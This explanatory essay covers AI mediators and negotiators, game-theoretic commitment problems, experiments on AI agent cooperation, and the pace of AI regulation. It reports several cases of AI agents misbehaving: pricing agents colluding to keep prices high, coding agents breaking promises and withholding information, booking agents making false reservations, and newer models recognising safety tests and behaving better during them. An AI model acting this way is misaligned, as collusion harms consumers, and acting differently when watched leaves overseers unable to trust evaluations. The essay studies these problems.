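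When interests conflict, a mediator can help if there is a compromise nobody has noticed. In one of DeepMind's sessions on compulsory voting, the system suggested that the government encourage turnout without fining people, which no participant had proposed. This is a modest version of what optimists hope for. It worked because most of the group cared about turnout and disliked coercion, and a solution existed that satisfied both concerns. If the only question had been who should pay a tax, better wording would not have helped much.

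Real stakes would also give people a reason to mislead the system. The Habermas Machine relies on participants writing what they think, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would do so in a real political contest. Criticism increases the minority's influence on the revised statement, so a participant who discovered this could gain by exaggerating his objections. Factory managers exploited a similar weakness in Soviet planning when they understated their capacity.

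An AI mediator cannot make people commit to an agreement or give it an authority they accept. Participants who endorse a group statement can later ignore it, and so can ministers. Governments could change this by promising in advance to hold a vote on any proposal that wins broad support, or to explain publicly why they rejected it. The promise would have to come from an institution that people already accept, and a legislature could still break it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also suggest using AI mediators for drafting legislation and international agreements, where the parties often have opposed interests and must settle more than the wording.

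## AI systems that negotiate and enforce agreements

An AI mediator can help people agree on a text, but it can't make them keep to it. Some researchers want AI to also bargain for each side, handle facts that neither side wants to reveal, and check or enforce the terms. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes some of the most detailed designs in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*.

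### Three jobs in one negotiation

Suppose a country with a hydroelectric dam lies upstream of a country with farms. The farmers want extra water in August. Releasing it then would cost the upstream country $110 million in lost electricity, and the water is worth only $100 million to the farmers, so no price would leave both better off.

In Forethought's design for finding deals, each government has an AI delegate that reads the government's documents, asks officials what matters most to them, and then consults them only on important questions. The delegates talk through a neutral AI mediator. After working through thousands of combinations, they might find that a release in June would cost only $40 million and still be worth $100 million to the farmers. Any payment between those figures would leave both countries better off.

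Both governments would rather hide their limits from each other. If the upstream country learns that its neighbour would pay $100 million, it will hold out for $99 million. So each could tell its limit only to the mediator. The mediator would announce a price if the limits overlap and otherwise report that no deal exists. It could run on hardware that hides its data even from the machine's operator and proves which program is running. Such hardware exists, but Forethought thinks the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today.

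Even if a mediator keeps both countries' limits secret, a country can still gain by lying about its own. If the mediator sets the price halfway between the limits, the upstream country gets $70 million. If it falsely claims that it needs $80 million, it gets $90 million. But if the downstream country's limit had been $60 million, the same lie would have prevented a deal that both wanted. Forethought acknowledges that no mediator can remove every incentive to lie without giving up many good deals, but hopes for one that rarely rewards lying.

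Then someone has to check that the water arrives. The dam's operating records would show this, but they might also reveal weak points in the power grid to an unfriendly neighbour. An AI auditor could read all the records, answer only the questions both governments had agreed on, state how sure it was that it had seen everything, and delete the data. The downstream country would already have paid the $70 million into an account that neither side controls, and an AI arbitrator would release the money when the water came. If too little came and the upstream country blamed a drought, the arbitrator would examine the evidence, and the loser could appeal to human judges.

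Forethought expects simple negotiation tools to be useful soon in low-stakes cases, while confidential monitoring is harder because it has to work even when people try to fool it. Many agreements between states are also harder to enforce than the river deal, because no third party can hold a great power's army the way a bank can hold $70 million until both sides have done their part.

### Why a rising power can't buy peace

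Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, each loses 0.05 and the winner keeps the prize from then on. A is growing stronger, so its chance of winning a war rises from 0.40 in the first period to 0.95 in the second.

| | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| **War now** | 2 × 0.60 − 0.05 = 1.15 | 2 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.75 |
| **Peace without binding promises** | At most 1.00 + 0.10 = 1.10 | At least 0.90 |
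| **A binding split** | 1.20 | 0.80 |

In the second period A can get 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 by fighting, so it will leave B no more than 0.10. Even if A gives B the whole prize in the first period, B ends up with 1.10, which is less than the 1.15 it expects from fighting now. B therefore attacks, although neither side has misjudged anything. (If war cost each side more than 0.075, B would rather wait, which is one way that very destructive weapons can keep the peace.)

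A and B would both do better with a binding split, for example one that gives B 0.60 in each period. But in the second period, A gets 0.40 by keeping its promise and 0.90 by fighting. B can believe the promise only if A would face a penalty of more than 0.50 for breaking it.

Clever substitutes for war fail for the same reason. Suppose everyone knows that state A would beat state B nine times out of ten. The two states could avoid the destruction by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B unless it lands on ten. But A could still go to war after a ten, which would cut B's overall chance of surviving as a state from 10 percent to 1 percent, so B won't agree to roll the die.

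### Giving the weapons to an AI

Some writers on AI think it could enforce agreements between rival powers. People within a country can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them, and the American states gained a similar enforcer when they accepted a federal government. Rival powers have never had an institution they would all trust with their weapons. These writers argue that an AI system might be built to follow agreed rules indefinitely, which no human government can guarantee.

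An older version of the argument is that advanced AI systems will coordinate with each other with far less effort than people do. Large companies lose effort to shirking, monitoring and office politics because their staff can't make an enforceable deal to stop. Two AI systems might inspect each other's workings, or jointly train a successor to pursue an agreed mixture of their goals and hand over their resources to it. With a single successor in control of the resources, there would be no separate sides left to break the agreement.

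Optimists add that political leaders may come to trust AI gradually, as it takes over more of their economies and armed forces, and that an enforcer needn't be perfect. The two-period example supports the second point. Suppose the enforcer holds A to its promise with probability r, and B gets only 0.10 in the second period if the enforcer fails. If A offers 0.60 in each period, B prefers the deal to war only if r is above 90 percent. The enforcer can be less reliable if A gives B more at the start. If A hands over the whole prize in the first period and promises 0.20 in the second, r has to be above only 50 percent.

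Even the 50 percent would be hard to establish, however, because the verifier would need checking too. An engineer who has every number inside an AI model still can't tell how it will behave in a situation nobody has tested. One side could sabotage a system that both had trained, and the tools for detecting sabotage would also need checking. The example also assumes that a failed enforcer only stops enforcing, but one that controlled weapons might use them.

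The enforcer would also have to be ready before the balance of power shifts, because in the second period A no longer needs a deal. Rapid progress in AI could cause such a shift, while building and testing an enforcer might take years. In the meantime, B may strike first. If A doubts that B would attack, A has a reason to drag out the talks, since it will get at least 0.90 by waiting. One side would also have to give up weapons first, and a dispute over who would do so sank the Baruch Plan. If one side grew so fast that it could dictate terms, the question of a fair enforcer would never come up.

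The table treats each state as a single player, but leaders would do the bargaining. Leaders whose AI systems are loyal to them personally might divide power and wealth among themselves and leave their citizens out. An army of machines would also be less likely than human soldiers to refuse an order to act against the public.

Even an honest settlement could be bad to keep for ever. The split of 1.20 to 0.80 reflects the two states' relative strength when they signed. A perfect enforcer would preserve it even if one population tripled or one government turned out to be monstrous. The parties could set a date for renegotiation, but A would use its new strength in those talks. B would foresee this and face the same problem it had before the agreement.

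These objections are much weaker against modest agreements. An AI system that counted missiles but didn't control them could reassure both sides, and would do far less damage if it failed. But it would leave most of the commitment problem unsolved, because B would know exactly how strong A was becoming and still couldn't rely on A to show restraint.

### AI negotiators in a real market

AI systems can already negotiate small deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company, which makes the Claude models, ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an AI agent bargained on each employee's behalf without human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One employee received a duplicate of a snowboard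 he already owned.

Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market that randomly assigned people's agents either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People didn't notice the difference, rating the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant perfectly fair. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

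So easier negotiation may help most people a little and the owners of the best models a lot. The experiment probably overstates how well AI negotiators perform, because the participants were colleagues with little reason to cheat each other over items such as ping-pong balls. Strangers with more at stake would look for weaknesses in each other's agents. According to *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), general-purpose models selling to several buyers concede too much, because their training rewards politeness, and fail to search for the buyer who would pay most. Researchers are collecting evidence quickly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) mentions a single competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents.

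### What makes AI agents cooperate

In Project Deal, each pair of agents could walk away from a bad offer. Social dilemmas are harder. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six AI systems, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, play four such games, one of which was the prisoner's dilemma. Each system was told to maximise its own points. In a single round with no other arrangements in place, all the recent models almost always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time.

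Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can, in theory, make cooperation the better choice for a selfish player. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 points instead of 2. A contract that makes the defector give the cooperator 2 points leaves the defector with 1, which is less than the 2 points for cooperating. The players could also hand their decisions to a shared program that cooperates if everyone has joined and defects otherwise.

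| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| **None** | 7% |
| **Records of how partners behaved before** | 23 to 32% |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% |
| **A shared program that decides for the players** | 70% |
| **Binding contracts** | 80% |

When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that gradually switched to whichever models scored best, each of the last three arrangements reached at least 99 percent. Without any arrangement, the same pressure made cooperation even rarer. Selfish competition among AI agents can therefore strengthen cooperation under the right rules. But the software carried out every contract automatically, so the experiment shows what AI agents do once the commitment problem is solved. Two rival states would still have to solve that problem.

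More capable models don't reliably cooperate better, even when there is no penalty for helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that needed information held by the other copies, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. Sharing carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent of what perfect cooperation would have achieved, while the weaker o3-mini managed 50 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 percent. When the software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could do the tasks. When the software made the requests and o3 had only to answer them, it reached 15 percent, so its low score came mostly from withholding information. A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information. All eight models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

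### Five agents and a shrinking lake

Sharing a natural resource involves both self-interest and the need to plan ahead. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, AI agents decided how much to take from a shared fishery, pasture or other resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that few models sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to think through the long-term effects of taking too much.

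In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five AI agents fish in the same lake. Each agent needed 7 fish a round, and the fish left after each round doubled in number, up to the lake's capacity. The agents could write laws, such as catch limits or fines, as short computer programs, and the software enforced any law that won a majority. Rehm ran the game 40 times in each condition with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

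Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 fish. It can supply 50 fish a round, and the agents need only 35. Of the communities that could make laws, 75 percent got through all twelve rounds without starvation, compared with 52.5 percent of those that could not. The difference is encouraging, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In another version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. Only 2.5 percent of the communities that could make laws then avoided starvation, and none of the others did.

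The agents could see what would save the group and often proposed laws to exile a member, but only 1.6 percent of these laws passed when the ballot showed who would be exiled. In a separate test with one fixed law, 8 percent of votes favoured it when it named the member to be removed, compared with 55 percent when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Starting the game with a shared reserve of 100 units raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, mostly because the agents voted to share out the reserve and kept everyone. As with the Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries, compensating those who stood to lose helped more than knowing the solution.

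### CooperBench and the value of a leader

Coding agents on the same team have no conflict of interest, so their failures show how well they can coordinate. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible but usually involve overlapping code. The agents can message each other, and they succeed only if their combined work passes the tests for both features.

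In January 2026, pairs of coding agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. The paired agents' messages were often vague or late, and the agents broke promises about what they would change. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes one agent warning its partner that adding a certain section of code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and then added it.

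Newer models have narrowed the gap. CooperBench (2026) reported in May that, with GPT-5.5, two equal partners succeeded on 51 percent of tasks and a single agent on 56 percent. In almost a third of the pairs, the partners copied each other's work and submitted identical code, losing one of the features. Teams with a leader, a shared task list and shared notes succeeded on 61 to 62 percent of tasks. In a smaller test of about 50 tasks, removing the notes cut successes from 31 to 15. The leader helped mainly by combining the two pieces of work into one program, which was nobody else's job, so even this kind of teamwork seems to need an accepted authority.

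Enforced rules help too. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents propose rules after failures, such as requiring review of any change to shared code, and built the approved rules into the software that runs the team. Their system solved 79 percent of CooperBench's tasks, but that figure isn't comparable with the earlier scores because it excludes 183 faulty tasks. In a fairer test of the same model on 47 tasks, a single agent solved 26 and pairs with enforced rules solved 28. That difference could easily be luck, but pairs without enforced rules had done worse than the single agent.

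Du and colleagues also tested existing rules on new teams of agents using GPT-5.6 Terra. Teams without the rules met 25.4 percent of the requirements in a software task, teams that could read them met 34.6 percent, and teams whose software also enforced them met 41.2 percent. Access to the written rules accounted for more than half of the total improvement, perhaps because these agents had no reason to break them.

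Larger teams remain harder to coordinate. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents that plan physical tasks together, average success fell from 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, among the newest models in any of these experiments, lost much less than weaker ones, so better models do seem to be better at teamwork. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) doubt that this will carry over to agents with different goals. In their example, restaurant-booking agents make false reservations to keep their users' options open, and the restaurants' agents overbook in response. Each agent does its own job perfectly, but tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full.

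### People with AI partners

People often cooperate less with a machine than with another person, and feel less guilty about exploiting it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review the evidence for this "machine penalty". In a 2019 experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people learned that their partner was a bot. A law requiring AI negotiators to identify themselves might therefore make them less effective, though people have a good claim to know whom they are dealing with.

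The penalty doesn't always appear. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three with a simple bot as the fourth member. In each of ten rounds, every player could contribute up to 100 tokens to a common fund, which grew by half and was then shared equally, so players got back only 37.5 percent of their own contributions. Some groups believed the fourth member was human and others believed it was an AI. This made no detectable difference to how much people contributed, and any real effect was probably smaller than 5 tokens. People responded mainly to how much the group as a whole had contributed.

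The players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell whether the AI was contributing its share. In a two-party negotiation, everyone can see what the machine does. Yasseri and colleagues report that rewards and punishments can reduce the bias against machine partners, which would favour designs like the river agreement, where payment depends on whether the water arrives.

They also warn that people find it easier to be dishonest through a machine, which may carry out instructions that a human representative would refuse. A government that would hesitate to have a diplomat lie might be more willing to have an AI delegate do it.

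### Collusion

Cooperation among sellers is often bad for everyone else. Two shops that set prices every day are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because each could win customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. If they cooperate, their customers pay higher prices. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, which makes it hard to prove that there was an agreement.

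AI agents can also collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, while pairs of different agents did so less. This is worrying if most shops rent their agents from the same few companies. A plain instruction not to collude brought prices down almost to cost.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) got a less reassuring result with DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Making the agents expect to pay damages brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor worked best. Incentives are also safer than instructions, because the shop writes the instructions and profits from high prices. If collusion earns two shops an extra $10 million and they have a 20 percent chance of getting caught,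 damages have to exceed $50 million to deter them.

It isn't always obvious which agreements are harmful. If two AI companies agree to delay their next models for more safety tests, they may be protecting the public, or they may be using safety as an excuse to avoid competing. Forethought wants better tools partly so that developers can agree to be cautious, but warns that the same tools could help companies collude against society or a small group plan a coup. It considers the risk lowest for tools that work in the open. But rival states would often need confidential tools, such as an intermediary that keeps a dam's records secret, and a cartel could use the same kind of intermediary to hide its own records.

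## Whether governments can keep pace with AI

Deciding which agreements between AI agents are useful and which are cartels falls mostly to governments. Many people doubt that governments can write rules for AI before the technology has changed.

### From Collingridge to a century in a decade

Doubts about whether governments can keep pace with technology are older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

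In Collingridge's dilemma, ignorance is the main obstacle to controlling a technology at first, and conflicting interests are the main obstacle later. Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant have added the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to guide it. If they are right, governments can fail even when they know what harm to expect. A legislature may take years to agree on a rule, and by then companies may have stopped selling the products it covers.

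AI could widen this gap by speeding up research. 80,000 Hours warns that it might compress a century of progress into a decade, leaving governments months to make decisions that once took years. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and 23 between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At ten times the speed, governments would have had about 16 months to reach the first agreement and 28 months to reach the second.

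This argument assumes that AI speeds up technology much more than it speeds up government. That is plausible for software, which a company can copy in seconds, but less so for medicines, which need trials in people, or for power stations, which someone has to build.

### How far AI advances while a law is pending

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force about 40 months later, in August 2024. An AI ability that doubles every 7 months would grow about fifty-fold (2^(40/7)) in that time.

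The seven-month figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

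Progress has sped up since METR first published the seven-month figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives shorter doubling times for recent models.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| **2019 to 2025** | About 7 months | 50-fold |
| **Since 2023** | 131 days | 630-fold |
| **Since 2024** | 89 days | 13,000-fold |

A model's horizon would grow from one hour to about 50 hours in the first row, nearly four months of full-time work in the middle row, or more than six years of full-time work in the last. The middle row is probably the best guide, because the last covers such a short period. But even the middle row's doubling time has a margin of error of 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of between 190-fold and 2,700-fold.

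Doubling the delay squares the growth factor. With a doubling time of 131 days, growth over 80 months would be about 400,000-fold. Few trends stay exponential for that long, which is a good reason not to treat such calculations as forecasts. They do show that the same delay can matter much more for a fast-moving technology than for a slow one.

### Benchmarks and real work

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

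It is less clear what the horizons mean for ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while real jobs involve colleagues, half-remembered decisions and vague goals. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of task length with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, using an 80 percent success rate. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found.

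If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would make little difference to the argument. It equals about five doublings, so performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by 22 months but improve just as fast. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, governments have more time than the table indicates. Naam's critics suggest that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of the other two companies.

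Models are also weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

The Remote Labor Index is a tougher test of practical ability. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even Fable falls short on most projects, but such a large rise in 13 months on real work is hard to explain as an artifact of simplified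 benchmarks.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The acceleration argument would be much stronger if AI were already doing a large share of AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, but attributed the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

METR then examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts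 RSI less than a year away.

Tom Davidson, who has studied this feedback loop, is more cautious in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but considers a runaway acceleration far from inevitable. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a shortage could still slow them down. The doubling that METR found rules out only the strongest version of this objection.

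Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but it leaves governments with the kind of private information problem Fearon described. They may have to decide how urgent a law is without seeing the best evidence.

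### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI, and it has taken effect in stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| **April 2021** | The Commission proposes the Act |
| **November 2022** | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| **June 2024** | The European Union adopts the Act |
| **August 2024** | The Act enters into force |
| **February 2025** | Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, begin to apply |
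| **August 2025** | Rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| **August 2026** | The Act's general application date, when the EU's AI Office gains its full enforcement role |
| **December 2027** | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply, 16 months late |
| **August 2028** | Rules for high-risk systems inside products such as lifts and toys begin to apply |

The release of ChatGPT illustrates the pacing problem. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add those rules halfway through the negotiations.

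The rest of the Act has aged better. Its "high-risk" uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan (Euronews, 2025). An unfair rejection harms an applicant in much the same way whether the software dates from 2021 or 2026.

The long wait for the high-risk rules was partly deliberate. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them as part of the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the member states failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The changes entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Union took 40 months to pass the Act and about eight to postpone part of it. Amending a law is easier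 than writing one, but this also shows that lawmakers can act quickly when they face a deadline and want the same result.

The rules were also postponed because companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would tell them how to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. Enforcing the rules without these standards might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. But the postponement also had political support, since dozens of European companies had lobbied for a pause in 2025.

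Other legislatures have moved faster by proposing less ambitious rules. METR's *Notes* list California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois among the rules for the most advanced models. California's legislature took up SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, so SB 53 moved quickly partly because it left out the most disputed provisions.

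### The Paris Call and the United Nations

National laws can't fully control a technology that companies develop in several countries and sell almost everywhere. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains some useful promises. Developers will keep the means to shut down their models, including during training, and disclose known risks. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting concerns. The signers also want a common framework for testing models and faster warnings about serious incidents.

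The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Developers promise to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they will largely decide what that means. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The Dutch government's page lists nine governments as signers, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Montreal Protocol, by comparison, could take effect only once countries responsible for two thirds of CFC consumption had joined.

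Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that AI is changing societies faster than institutions can adapt. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wants countries to build on two existing UN bodies: a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence and a forum where they can all discuss it.

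Even if a global agreement took only a year, which would be very fast, the best models' time horizons would grow about sevenfold in that time at METR's 131-day doubling time. The framework might also be no more binding than the Paris Call. A shared scientific panel mostly gives countries better information, and it is not obvious that a lack of information kept countries out of the Paris Call.

Testing is also falling behind, and both initiatives rely on it. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in its set had completion times from people who had done them, because hiring an expert for days is expensive. METR's notes also describe an experiment in which newer models were better at distinguishing tests of their behaviour from tests of their abilities, often because the setting looked fake. A model that recognises a safety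 test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

### Why Asilomar was easier

Governments have sometimes kept up with a new technology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

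In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to resume the experiments. Ordinary experiments needed only careful laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into official guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after Berg's letter.

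Several things made this easier than regulating AI. The NIH paid for much of the research and could withdraw the money, so scientists already accepted its authority and had good reason to keep their word. Few laboratories could do the work, and they published their results. The precautions delayed most experiments without forbidding them. Almost no industry existed to object, since Genentech, the first major company in the field, was founded only two months before the guidelines. AI developers, by contrast, have private money, secret methods and large revenues, and governments see them as important to national power.

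The Asilomar guidelines, however, did not bind private companies, and the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union secretly used the new methods to develop such weapons.

The feared accidents didn't happen, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1979. Collingridge would probably have approved, because he thought that people who can't predict a technology's effects should favour choices they can easily reverse. Strict early rules that officials can loosen are one example, much like the Dutch flood plans that leave room to raise a dike later. The approach works only if officials do loosen the rules and nobody gains a decisive lead by ignoring them in the meantime.

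### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Governments and companies also acted quickly in a much more recent case. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before the public, and withheld their methods. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery, according to *The Record*. Both companies brought forward their own switch to newer encryption to the first half of 2027.

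This response came within days, partly because the remedy had already been developed for a different threat. The US government's standards institute had begun looking for new encryption methods in 2016 because it feared that quantum computers would one day break the old ones, and it published the first standards in 2024. The companies believe these standards are unaffected.

The incentives also helped, because governments, banks and AI companies all lose if criminals can read encrypted messages, and nobody had to agree on who should give up a profitable product. Replacing the old encryption everywhere will still take years, so it is too early to call this a complete success.

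### How slowly businesses adopt AI

Businesses have adopted AI much more slowly than AI companies have improved it. Census Bureau figures reported by *Fortune* in December 2026 show that a quarter of American businesses use AI. The share was about 4 percent in late 2023, but part of the rise is due to the Bureau broadening its question. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 16 percent of American employees said they use AI every day. McKinsey found that only 37 percent of companies report any effect from AI on operating profit, a share that has stopped growing.

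Slow adoption gives governments more time to deal with effects that depend on widespread use. A model that could do an accountant's work can't replace many accountants until firms have bought it, connected it to their records and learned to trust it. Governments can probably update laws on unemployment insurance or professional liability as firms adopt the models, rather than each time the models improve.

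But slow adoption gives little protection from dangers that need only a few users. The companies found the weaknesses in cryptography with models that no business had bought. A criminal group or a government agency with one capable model could do serious damage while most offices were still using AI to edit emails. The pacing problem is therefore worse for hacking and weapons than for jobs.

### Using the laws that already exist

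Sceptics of the pacing problem point out that governments usually have some existing law that applies to AI. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether a person or a machine writes the message. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal needed no law about chatbots to order Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

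General rules also last longer than detailed ones, because a duty to take reasonable care covers inventions the legislature never imagined. But courts have to work out the details, usually after someone has been harmed.

They also work poorly when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a $5 billion precaution would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, saving society $100 billion on average. A company worth $300 billion can't lose more than that, however large the damages, so the precaution would save the company only $3 billion on average. A company that cared only about money would skip it. For risks of this size, governments need rules that apply before the harm occurs, such as mandatory testing or insurance.

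### Speeding up government

Legislatures can move quickly when they want to. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law in March 2020, six days after the government introduced it. Such haste leaves little time to notice mistakes, but a law doesn't have to take 40 months to pass. Governments can also pass a short law that sets the goals and lets an agency update the details.

AI could help with some of the work, such as summarising thousands of consultation responses, comparing drafts and looking for loopholes. 80,000 Hours argues that getting good verification tools even a few months earlier could matter if it let governments secure safety commitments before dangerous systems arrive.

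How much time AI can save in lawmaking depends on which stages take longest. Suppose a law takes 40 months, with 10 spent on research and drafting and 30 on bargaining, votes and waiting. If AI makes research and drafting ten times faster, the law still takes 31 months. If AI's abilities double every 131 days, saving those nine months would reduce their growth before the law passes from 630-fold to about 150-fold. Shortening the other 30 months would help more, and that mostly requires people to settle their differences sooner.

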